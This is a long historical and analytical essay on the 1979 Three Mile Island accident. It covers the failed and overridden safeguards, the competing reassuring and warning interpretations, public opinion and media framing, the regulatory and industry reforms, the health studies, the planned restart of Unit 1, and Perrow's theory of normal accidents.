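Some hydrogen had also collected in a bubble above the core. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an engineering history, describes a reasonable worry that the bubble would expand if the pressure fell and interfere with the flow of water. Over the weekend, NRC officials also came to believe, mistakenly, that oxygen was building up in the bubble and that it might explode inside the reactor vessel. The water held enough spare hydrogen to recombine with any oxygen that formed. Officials discussed evacuating people up to 20 miles away before the agency slowly confirmed that there was no danger of an explosion.

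*The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-miss at a nuclear plant, had opened on 16 March, twelve days before the accident. In the film, operators trust a stuck water gauge and almost uncover the core. Investigators conclude that the plant is safe, but a shift supervisor then discovers that a contractor faked its inspection records. One character says a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Journalists who knew little about reactors therefore arrived with a vivid idea of the worst outcome, and many used the film to explain events to their audiences.

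The Kemeny Commission nevertheless found most of the coverage balanced, and traced many errors to confused official sources. Anne Trunk, a commissioner who lived near the plant, disagreed. She thought the networks' evening news had terrified people by dwelling on what might happen. The film probably made the public quicker to imagine a catastrophe, but it was NRC officials who recommended evacuation on Friday and warned of an explosion on Saturday.

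### Which safeguards worked, failed or were overridden

| Safeguard | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods | Worked | Stopped the chain reaction after eight seconds |
| Relief valve | Failed | Opened correctly, then stuck open |
| Relief valve indicator | Misled the crew | Showed the signal to close, not the valve's position |
| Emergency water for the steam generators | Failed for eight minutes | Pumps started, but closed valves blocked them |
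| High-pressure injection | Overridden | Started automatically; operators cut it back |
| Casing of the fuel rods | Failed | Broke in about 90% of the rods |
| Containment structure | Worked | Withstood the hydrogen explosion |
| Automatic sealing of the containment | Late, then overridden | Took nearly four hours; operators reopened some pipes |
| Iodine filters | Partly failed | Earlier misuse had used up some of the charcoal |

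A containment building can hold radioactive material in only if the pipes through its walls are shut. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* (1980) explains why the pipes at Three Mile Island stayed open for so long. The building sealed automatically only when the pressure inside rose by 4 pounds per square inch, however high the radiation, and the operators had kept the pressure down by running the building's coolers and fans. In 1975 the NRC had introduced a rule that containments must seal on any two of three signals: rising pressure, rising radiation and the start of emergency cooling. But the rule exempted plants that already had construction permits, including Three Mile Island.

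The delay in sealing the containment building made little difference, because the operators reopened pipes that carried cooling water to the auxiliary building next door after the containment had sealed. Some of these pipes leaked, and radioactive gas escaped from the auxiliary building to the outside.

### The reassuring reading

Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, gave the first reassuring account. On the morning of the accident, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on its assurances to reporters, including that all safety equipment had worked properly. By late afternoon he told them the company had given conflicting information. Other supporters of nuclear power worried more about the politics. In The Patriot's *‘I Can’t Think of a Worse Time for This to Happen’* (1979), published the day after the accident, they lamented its timing because the industry already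 faced severe criticism.

On 6 April, a Pennsylvania newspaper published a fuller argument in *Nuclear plants safe, episode shows* (Rusher, 1979), a column by the publisher of the conservative magazine National Review. Rusher pointed out that the reactor had begun to shut down automatically and that the radiation outside was far below dangerous levels. State officials had compared an hour at the highest level outside the plant to less than a second of a dental X-ray. "The significant fact is not how much happened, but how little," Rusher wrote. He added that no accident at an American commercial reactor had ever killed anyone, while coal, the main alternative, had 139 fatal mining accidents in 1977 alone.

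The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, went further in a two-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal on 31 July, titled "I Was the Only Victim of Three-Mile Island". Teller, who was 71, had suffered a heart attack in May after working 20 hours a day to rebut the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Jane Fonda, the star of *The China Syndrome*. He blamed Fonda for the heart attack and said reactors were not dangerous. Today in Science History's *Three-Mile Island Quotes* reproduces the advertisement's best-known passage.

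*'Jane Fonda caused my heart attack'* (1979), a Reuters report in The Press, adds that Teller expected the accident to make nuclear power even safer. It also reports that Dresser Industries, a Texas maker of machinery for the oil and coal industries, paid about $27,400 for the advertisement. Dresser had made the relief valve that stuck open.

Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and a member of the Kemeny Commission, made the best technical case for reassurance. He signed the commission's report in October but added his own view that the accident demonstrated "that the equipment is effective". He wrote that the injection pumps had started when they should and the containment had held. Without the operators' errors, he thought, the accident would have been minor. The core had also suffered less damage than earlier government studies had predicted for such poor cooling.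 Pigford concluded that nothing in the investigation was a reason to curtail nuclear power.

Some supporters of nuclear power joked about the lack of casualties. In a preface added to later printings of *The Health Hazards of Not Going Nuclear*, Beckmann (1976) called the accident the only major disaster in history in which nobody had died, been hurt or fallen ill.

### The warning reading

The critics' first charge was that the authorities had broken a promise. In *Nuclear threat to Pennsylvania*, von Hoffman (1979) told British readers that Americans had heard for three decades that such an accident could not happen, and that it was less likely than a meteor falling on Manhattan. The Reactor Safety Study's claim was slightly different. Its summary had compared meteors with reactor accidents that killed large numbers of people, and Three Mile Island was not one of those. But few people outside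 the industry understood the difference between a ruined core and a public disaster, and the industry had not tried very hard to explain it.

A week later, in an article excerpted in The Nation's *March 28, 1979* (2015), McKinley Olson argued more broadly that nuclear technology could neither tolerate nor contain a major accident, and that major accidents were bound to happen in a world of human error, faulty products, war and earthquakes. An anti-nuclear protest on 7 April had already drawn 15,000 people outside San Francisco's city hall. *Nuclear Power*, a libertarian essay, describes the protesters as a minority who believed they had become a majority overnight. It blames politicians, rather than greedy capitalists, for bringing the country to Three Mile Island.

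The Kemeny Commission had 12 members, including an environmentalist, a union leader and a state governor, and it took more than 150 depositions. It warned about problems with people and organisations. Other investigators had blamed operator error, and the commissioners agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But they also found that the operators were poorly trained, that their written procedures were confusing and that the control room did not suit an emergency. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had each described the problem with the pressuriser more than a year before the accident. Engineers at the manufacturer had also described it after Davis-Besse, but none of these warnings had reached the plants. The commissioners wrote that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".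 They wanted fundamental changes in the NRC and the industry, above all in their attitudes.

Russell Peterson, president of the National Audubon Society, took the warning further than his fellow commissioners. He called the accident a "near-miss" and was convinced that the complexity of nuclear plants, combined with ordinary human failings, would lead to a much worse accident somewhere. Another commissioner, Arizona's governor Bruce Babbitt, doubted that every electricity company that wanted a reactor was competent to run one.

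The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. Rogovin's team likewise concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management rather than equipment. They expected similar accidents unless the industry and the NRC changed fundamentally, and warned that the next one might cause the harm to the public that this one had narrowly avoided.

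The accident also shook some people who had spent their careers on nuclear power. Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for almost two decades. He wrote in *Nuclear Energy* that he had long worried about where companies built reactors and how they managed them, but that he had been comfortable with the industry's record before Three Mile Island.

### How close the core came to melting down

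Nobody could look inside the reactor in 1979, so investigators worked from temperature and radiation readings and the amount of hydrogen. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that fuel in the upper 30 to 40% of the core may have exceeded 4,000°F, and parts of it may have reached the melting point of 5,200°F. An NRC study suggested that up to a few tons of fuel could have liquefied at a lower temperature by dissolving in the surrounding metal. Argonne National Laboratory thought this unlikely. Engineers who opened the vessel in the 1980s found far more melted fuel than any of these estimates allowed for.

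To find out whether the accident had nearly become a catastrophe, the commissioners asked what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. In some of their scenarios, the outcome was better than the real one. In several others, more radioactive iodine escaped, but still too little to endanger the public. Two or three led to further melting of the fuel, with consequences that were hard to calculate.

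They then considered a full meltdown, in which the fuel melts through the steel vessel and falls to the containment floor. They calculated that the building and the rock under it would very probably have prevented a large release. But this assumed that the floor would hold enough water to cover the fuel, and that someone would keep removing heat for many months. They did not examine further operator errors, or whether the doors and the openings for pipes and cables would hold. The result also applied only to this plant, which stood on bedrock.

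The commissioners therefore gave no firm answer on how close the accident had come to catastrophe. They decided they did not need one, because the accident was already too serious to tolerate.

Rogovin's team were more definite about the core. They calculated that if the backup valve had not been closed at 6:22, a large part of the fuel would have begun to melt within 30 to 60 minutes. Like the other inquiry, they thought the containment would probably have survived, although thousands of people would have had to leave as a precaution and there might have been serious consequences nearby. Their calculation makes the uncertainty over who closed the valve, and why, more disturbing, because if Frederick's second account is right, the crew stopped a meltdown by trying the last thing they could think of.

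Neither inquiry tried to settle whether the United States should keep using nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission declined to judge how safe is safe enough or to compare nuclear power with other energy sources, because the answers depended on economics, the environment and foreign policy as well as safety. The commissioners did vote on a temporary halt to new construction permits. Eight of the twelve supported at least one version, but no version got the seven votes it needed. Peterson later complained that a minority had resisted anything that might delay construction. Pigford treated the same votes as a rejection of any halt.

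### Why so little radiation escaped

In the reassuring reading, little dangerous radiation escaped, and the safeguards were the reason. The evidence available in 1980 supported the first claim much better than the second.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the accident released 13 to 17 curies (units of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine into the environment, along with 2.4 to 13 million curies of gases such as xenon. Iodine is much more dangerous because it collects in the thyroid gland, whereas these gases disperse and the body hardly absorbs them. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, which means roughly a 50% chance of no extra deaths and a 35% chance of one. About 325,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. The Commission found that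 the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

Some critics still reject these figures. Speaking for an anti-nuclear group, Judson (2019), in *NIRS Statement at Three Mile Island 40th Anniversary Press Conference*, put the release at up to 100 million curies, about ten times the official estimate. If people's doses had also been ten times higher, the projection would rise to seven deaths, still too few to detect. So the public was exposed to much less radiation than it had feared, unless the official estimates are wrong by far more than Judson suggests.

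The safeguards explain only part of this. About 10.6 million curies of iodine ended up in water on the containment floor, and another 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The containment building held that water and survived the explosion. But some 4 million curies, nearly a fifth of the iodine the investigators accounted for, had reached tanks in the auxiliary building, which was outside the containment and had partly spent filters.

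Most of this iodine did not escape because it remained dissolved in water. The commissioners attributed the very low release to this chemistry and asked for more research on it, since earlier studies had predicted that much more iodine would escape. No designer had planned for it as a safeguard. It was partly luck, although one could expect the same at other reactors if their damaged fuel stayed wet.

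Rusher was therefore right about the dose but wrong to attribute the release to a separate accident that happened at the same time. It came from the same damaged core. Olson was wrong that a plant could not contain a major accident, because Three Mile Island mostly did. But only one of its three barriers, the containment, was left, and it leaked. The casing had broken in most of the fuel rods, and the cooling system had stood open for over two hours.

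The hardest disagreement was over whether the operators counted as part of the safety system. After the Browns Ferry fire, officials had counted a resourceful crew among the safeguards, while critics looked only at the equipment. After Three Mile Island, the two sides switched positions. Pigford could say that the safeguards had worked because he judged the equipment separately from its operators. The Kemeny Commission insisted that the operators were a safety system too, and that this system had failed. The commission's view is more useful for estimating risk, since no reactor runs without a crew. Pigford himself conceded that designers and regulators had paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the equipment.

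The industry's past record was also hard to interpret. Pigford stressed that American commercial reactors had run for a combined 480 years without any identifiable effect on the public's physical health. But those 480 reactor-years included one wrecked core. At that rate, one of the 72 reactors then operating would have its core wrecked about every seven years. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from one in 86 reactor-years to one in about 19,000, so even the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was just outside it.

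The commissioners concluded from the same study's figures for small leaks that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 reactor-years. The study's estimate for core melts was so much lower because it assumed the safeguards would keep nearly all such leaks from melting the core. The injection pumps at Three Mile Island would have done that if the operators had left them running.

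## 1979–2026: which reading of Three Mile Island prevailed, and where

The Kemeny Commission published its report at the end of October 1979, seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then, regulators and reactor owners were already treating the accident as a warning, although the owners still told the public that the safeguards had worked. Journalists mostly presented it as a warning too. The public was more divided, and polls suggest that the accident changed fewer minds than the anti-nuclear movement had hoped.

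### Public opinion

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, compared more than forty polls from April 1979 to January 1980. Harris pollsters regularly asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants, so their results show clearly how opinion changed.

| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
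| Shortly after the accident | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979, around the Kemeny report | Below zero, twice |
| January 1980 | 12 |

The report on the accident seems to have reduced support for nuclear power almost as much as the accident itself did. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the autumn drop, because if each poll questioned about 1,500 people, the lead would seldom move more than seven points by chance.

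In October a presidential commission reported that the companies and the regulator were not up to the job. This may have been new to people, who in April had heard that a reactor had broken and nobody had died. But support recovered again within about two months, so people may have been reacting to the renewed coverage as much as to the findings. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cited research suggesting that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of news coverage.

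Opinions about the safety of existing plants barely changed. In October 1978, 26% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were very safe, 38% said somewhat safe and 28% said not so safe. In the week after the accident, the figures were 21%, 46% and 30%. The share who called the plants at least somewhat safe rose slightly, from 64% to 67%.

In three early polls, between 50% and 75% of people rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, and people who half expected an accident had little reason to change their view of reactors when one happened. Support for more plants also depends on trust in the people who will run them, and consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger. However, the reviewers had no later answers to the safety question, so the Kemeny report could have changed people's views on safety.

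Resources for the Future also noticed that people saw the accident as reassuring or as a warning according to what they already thought of nuclear power. The psychologist Scott Plous later reproduced this pattern in experiments. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of people who were neutral about the anti-nuclear movement fell by nine percentage points, and the shares who sympathised with it and who opposed it both rose.

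Many people were still undecided, and opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on the safety assurances pollsters included in the question. At least two-thirds approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards.

People near the plant lost trust over the year after the accident. In early April 1979, 69% of residents within fifteen miles approved of how the government had managed the emergency. In a March 1980 survey, only 32% of local residents approved. Walker links the fall to the Kemeny and Rogovin reports, the published transcripts of NRC meetings during the crisis, and continuing fears about radiation.

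That same month, about 500 people packed a fire hall in Middletown, near the plant, and shouted at NRC officials who wanted to vent radioactive krypton from the containment so workers could go in. Harold Denton, the agency's main spokesman during the accident, called the health risk trivial. Governor Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for a second opinion. Its team, which included many of the best-known critics of nuclear power, agreed that venting would not harm anyone's health. The company vented the gas that summer, and residents put up with it. They seem to have found the reassurance easier to accept from critics who had nothing to gain by giving it.

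People came to associate Three Mile Island with the far worse accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in 1986. A poll in May 1986 found that 78% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, although a majority still did not want to close the existing ones. In 2002, two children's books about Three Mile Island appeared in series on disasters that also covered the Titanic. By 2025, 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

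### How journalists framed the accident

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published the best-known study of this coverage in 1989. They collected television news, news magazine articles, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from several periods between 1945 and the Chernobyl accident, and sorted them into a few interpretive "packages". A package combines a central idea about what is at stake with the images and catchphrases used to express it.

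For two decades, one interpretation of nuclear power had almost no competition. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, describes this "progress package", which presented nuclear power as a matter of society's commitment to technology and economic growth. When part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, journalists barely covered it. Gamson and Modigliani compared this accident with Three Mile Island. The public argued little over what the Fermi accident meant because few people had heard of it, and those who had did not yet have another way to interpret it.

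By 1979 there were several rival interpretations of nuclear power, or "packages". According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, two of them dominated coverage of Three Mile Island. In the "public accountability" package, the problem was companies that put profit first and officials who failed to control them. In the "runaway technology" package, people had unleashed something they could no longer control. *Time* magazine put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

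Both packages support reading the accident as a warning, but they lead to different remedies. People who blame bad management can ask for better management, as the Kemeny Commission did, but people who think the technology is out of control would see little value in better training.

Supporters of nuclear power could still fit the accident into a story of progress. The Los Angeles Times quotes the British journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote in 1989 that "the fail-safe system worked". He blamed scare coverage for almost paralysing the American industry. Gamson and Modigliani were more cautious about the media's power, arguing that people combine the news with their own experience and conversations, so the dominant interpretation in the media doesn't simply become public opinion. The 1979 polls fit this account, since judgements of safety held steady even though most of the coverage was alarming.

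### What the regulator changed

The NRC suspended new construction permits and operating licences while it studied the accident. It also fined Metropolitan Edison $155,000, a record at the time and the most the law allowed. President Carter's advisers endorsed 38 of the Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations. They rejected the most controversial one, which would have replaced the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

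Many of the reforms corrected something that had gone wrong on the morning of the accident. An NRC task force called for instruments that showed the actual position of the relief valve and the level of water in the core. Operators had to spend more time in simulators. Each plant got a dedicated telephone line to NRC headquarters and at least one full-time government inspector. A new office began collecting and studying operating reports from every plant so that the agency would notice the next incident like the one at Davis-Besse before it became more serious.

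Emergency planning caused more trouble. The NRC told state and local governments to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant, and for contaminated food within about fifty. From August 1980 it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory plan. The agency could not force a state or county to write one, so the rule gave local opponents something close to a veto. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant. The owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

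The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes the accident as the start of stricter rules and enforcement, which a Republican Congress attacked in the 1990s.

### The owners inspect each other

Reactor owners moved faster than the government. Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives had formed a committee, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It began work the next month with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200.

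INPO has no legal authority and works mainly through inspections by people who run other reactors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, described how these inspections worked around 2010. About twenty people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other companies who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, where they also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies, and another week or two writing and reviewing their findings.

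INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, most of the rest got a 2, and between 10% and 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

The industry's collective insurer also considers the grade when it sets a reactor's insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The owners share the insurer's losses, so they have a reason to charge a badly run plant more. INPO cannot fine a company, but a poor grade embarrasses it and raises its insurance costs.

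INPO could be harsh. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, routinely slept on duty, and shut the plant down for two years. INPO pressed the company's board into replacing the chief executive.

Many owners were meanwhile telling the public that the safeguards had worked. Feeney, in *Nuclear snow job*, criticised the large sums that manufacturers and trade groups spent playing down the accident at electricity customers' expense. Owners could say the safeguards had worked and still regard Three Mile Island as a full-scale accident, because they and the public feared different things. Most of the public feared radiation, and little of the dangerous kind had escaped. Owners also feared losing a reactor, and no safeguard had prevented that. The plant's owner was left with an enormous clean-up bill and two reactors producing nothing.

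The owners also knew that a second accident, at anybody's plant, could finish the whole industry. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, regards what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The owners also hoped that policing themselves would keep the NRC out of their management. Pigford's view that the equipment had worked and the people had failed made self-regulation easier to explain, because an owner could defend the design in public and retrain the staff in private.

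INPO kept the two messages apart by keeping its reports secret. Secrecy probably made the inspectors blunter and the companies more candid, but it could also leave the public uninformed about safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's inspections instead of its own. But about twelve times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. One of these problems was wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, which the public might not have learned about. The report recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already told the industry.

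The industry now cites INPO to reassure people about nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, stresses in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* that the accident injured nobody, then cites the steady improvement in plant performance since 1979 as proof of INPO's influence. Performance did improve. Plants produced power 50% to 60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later, and emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses also fell. It is less clear how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC introduced new rules at the same time and every operator was gaining experience.

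### Did the accident end reactor orders?

No American company ordered a reactor for decades after 1978. The industry's decline had begun before the 1979 accident, though people on both sides of the nuclear debate have blamed or credited the accident for the gap in orders. Power companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident.

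*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a longer piece by Koomey and Hultman, gives the economic background. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%, at which doubling takes 23 years. Power companies had ordered plants for the faster rate and kept building. They normally aimed for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then climbed to about 20%, which badly hurt anyone borrowing for a plant that would take many years to finish.

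Builders had made things worse by starting construction on some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent generators, so investors could no longer count on customers to pay for cost overruns. French reactors also became more expensive and took longer to build, though France had no comparable accident.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If they are even roughly right, reading the accident as a warning did far more harm than the accident itself. But they start from an old official goal of 1,000 plants by the year 2000, and the industry had fallen far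 behind that goal before 1979. In 1975, President Ford was hoping for only 200 plants within a decade.

The accident probably mattered more to reactors that were already under construction. New NRC requirements raised their costs and delayed some of them, as Koomey accepts, and companies had abandoned 28 plants by early 1985. The accident may also have discouraged orders later, once demand had caught up with supply, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In 2008, three decades after Three Mile Island, a company in Georgia ordered two new reactors, which started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original budget. The delays and overruns look a lot like the industry's problems in the years before the accident.

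### The melted core

In the days after the accident, the NRC thought that 2% to 15% of the core was damaged and that any melting was insignificant. Nobody could see the fuel for more than three years. In July 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the reactor and found an empty space where the upper part of the core should have been, with a heap of rubble below it. The company said it was encouraged, because rubble did not mean the fuel had melted. In 1985 inspectors found strong evidence that some of it had, and by 1988 the estimate was that about half the core had melted.

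Critics saw this as strong evidence that the experts had not understood their own reactor. Officials had debated evacuation that weekend without knowing that the core had melted. Walker believes that if they had known, they would have recommended a full evacuation and Thornburgh would have ordered it.

Supporters drew the opposite lesson. The meltdown that everyone had feared had now happened without a public disaster. Some critics had wrongly claimed that a melted core would inevitably break through the containment. Even the steel vessel around the core had survived, though nobody had designed it for such heat. Researchers worked out that a small pool of water at the bottom of the vessel had cooled the first fuel to arrive, which hardened into a crust and protected the steel from the rest. Some suggested that this was a safety margin designers had not known about.

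The discovery showed that a serious accident was easier to cause than the industry had thought, but less likely to reach the public than its critics had thought. A five-year international project ended in 1993 without determining how close the vessel came to failing. Its researchers could say only that the vessel was stronger than experts had believed. Some authorities took the tiny release of iodine as proof that the NRC's rules greatly overestimated the danger, but experiments in the mid-1980s suggested that another severe accident might release more.

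### The health studies and the dispute over them

The reassuring reading also depends on nobody having been harmed. State health officials found no rise in infant deaths after the accident, and a 1985 study found no excess cancer deaths within twenty miles. Many cancers take longer than six years to develop, so the study could not settle whether the accident had harmed anyone.

A team led by Maureen Hatch of Columbia University examined hospital records from 1975 to 1985 for people living within ten miles of the plant. One member, Jan Beyea, was a prominent critic of nuclear power who had earlier pointed out gaps in the radiation data. In 1990 the team reported a small rise in cancers in 1982, but it did not match the pattern of exposure, and they suggested that stress might explain it.

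In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased with exposure, inferred that the plant had released more radiation than officials had reported, and accused Hatch's team of ruling this out in advance. Hatch, Beyea and their co-author Mervyn Susser called the new article "tendentious and unbalanced".

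The argument was largely about how far to trust the official doses. If they were right, the radiation was far too weak to cause a visible rise in cancer, so any correlation had to come from chance or another cause. But the same correlation was evidence of higher doses if the official figures might be wrong. Some independent measurements support the official view. Inspectors found only traces of radioactive iodine in local milk, and whole-body scans of 721 residents found no abnormal radiation traceable to the accident. However, these tests would have missed a brief exposure to poorly absorbed gases such as xenon.

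Evelyn Talbott's team at the University of Pittsburgh followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. Through 1998, their cancer death rate was almost exactly as expected. Talbott found slightly more cancers among people who might have received higher doses, but warned that a researcher who runs twenty or more analyses should expect a few to look significant by chance. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

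Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the accident caused little or no cancer, though it does not quite rule out a small effect. The Nuclear Energy Institute's list of studies includes Hatch's and Talbott's but omits Wing's. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of about 2,000 plaintiffs, ruling that they had not shown that they received enough radiation to make them ill.

### Reopening the undamaged reactor

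The accident destroyed the plant's Unit 2 reactor. Unit 1 was closed for refuelling that morning, and the NRC kept it closed for six and a half years. The delay was partly Metropolitan Edison's fault. Two supervisors cheated in their licensing exams, and the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Its parent company replaced the responsible executives, and in May 1985 the NRC voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. When the reactor restarted that October, only about fifty people protested.

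Unit 1 then supplied more than 800,000 homes until September 2019, when its owner closed it with fifteen years left on its licence. It had become too expensive to compete. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the main reasons for such closures.

Three Mile Island's Unit 1 is now due to reopen. Its owner, Constellation Energy, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former nuclear executive, and agreed in 2024 to sell its power to Microsoft for twenty years. AI data centres have made steady electricity valuable again. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that the government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart Crane and two other closed plants, in Michigan and Iowa. No commercial reactor is known to have restarted after its owner began to decommission it.

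In September 2026 the NRC and the Department of Energy found that the Three Mile Island restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation aims to produce power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026), and regulators told a public meeting in July that the plant could do so by the middle of that year. Some people there were still worried, according to the headline of The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

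Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to all three restarts. He told the Associated Press that the owners could make the plants safe if they spent enough, but that they were not doing so. His example is extreme weather, which is becoming worse than anything the designers planned for in the 1970s.

The restarts coincide with the biggest overhaul of the NRC since the years after the accident. In 2024 Congress told the agency to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its radiation limits and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, says the restarts show how fast regulators can work.

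In his executive order, Trump complains that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the cost. He contrasts the many reactors approved up to 1978 with the handful since and blames regulation, which puts him on one side of the old dispute about reactor orders. If Hultman and Koomey are right, quicker approvals will help less than the White House hopes. Unit 1 fits their view. It closed because its power was too expensive, and it is reopening because a customer will pay more.

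The record since 1979 is part of the evidence on whether looser rules are safe. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melting. At the earlier rate of one wrecked core in 480 reactor-years, we would expect about eight, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 4,000. So the true rate must have fallen sharply or been much lower all along. People who think it fell will want to keep the rules that followed the accident, while those who think it was always low can argue that many of the rules were never needed.

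## 1984–2016: research on why people read the same near-miss differently

The argument over Three Mile Island prompted researchers to ask why people who agree on the facts of an accident disagree about what it means. Sociologists studied whether any organisation can run a dangerous technology safely for decades. Psychologists gave people short accounts of narrow escapes and found that most were reassured unless the account made the danger vivid. Political scientists studied how one interpretation comes to prevail in public, which the psychologists' experiments could not show.

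### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission on the organisational side of the accident, but disagreed with much of what the commissioners concluded. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that nobody could have prevented it. Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* extended the argument in 1984 to chemical plants, aircraft, dams and other technologies. It has five steps:

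1. Parts break and people make mistakes. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason.
2. In some systems, small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand in time. Perrow called this interactive complexity.
3. In some systems, trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow called this tight coupling. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs.
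4. Adding safeguards makes a system more complex, which creates new ways for failures to combine.
5. Complexity calls for operators who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. An organisation cannot fully provide both.

Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard its staff try to avoid one. He thought society should consider giving up a technology if such an accident could kill huge numbers of people. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even though they may be rare. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, he compared them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once.

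Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow thought it unfair to blame the crew for cutting back the injection pumps, because their instruments did not show that the core was short of water and some experts shared their fear of filling the pressuriser. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to leave the pumps running. Perrow reports that this advice proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and that the company moved back towards its old instructions. This suggests that the remedy in Bert Dunn's memo was less simple than it looks in hindsight.

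Perrow also predicted that owners would resist this kind of explanation, because blaming the complexity of the plant would mean admitting that another accident was coming. They would rather call an accident a freak event, for which nobody is liable. If they could not, they would blame one broken part or one careless person, because they could then repair the part or retrain the person and carry on. Babcock & Wilcox did this two months after Three Mile Island, blaming a single valve and the operators.

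Perrow's use of near-misses was not always careful. In 1971 a B-52 bomber flying towards a nuclear plant in Michigan crashed about two miles short of it. Perrow argued that a direct hit would not have been a freak event, because pilots from a nearby base routinely flew low over the plant despite warnings not to. This is a good point, but his 1981 article puts the bomber two seconds from the plant, which would require it to fly at 3,600 miles per hour. Perrow's book gives twenty seconds, and Ohio University calculates a range of 12 to 36 seconds.

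A more serious problem is that Perrow could interpret any accident as a warning. The article says that after studying an accident closely, one can always say that "it was just luck that saved it from being worse". If that is true of every accident, saying it about Three Mile Island doesn't show how dangerous that accident was.

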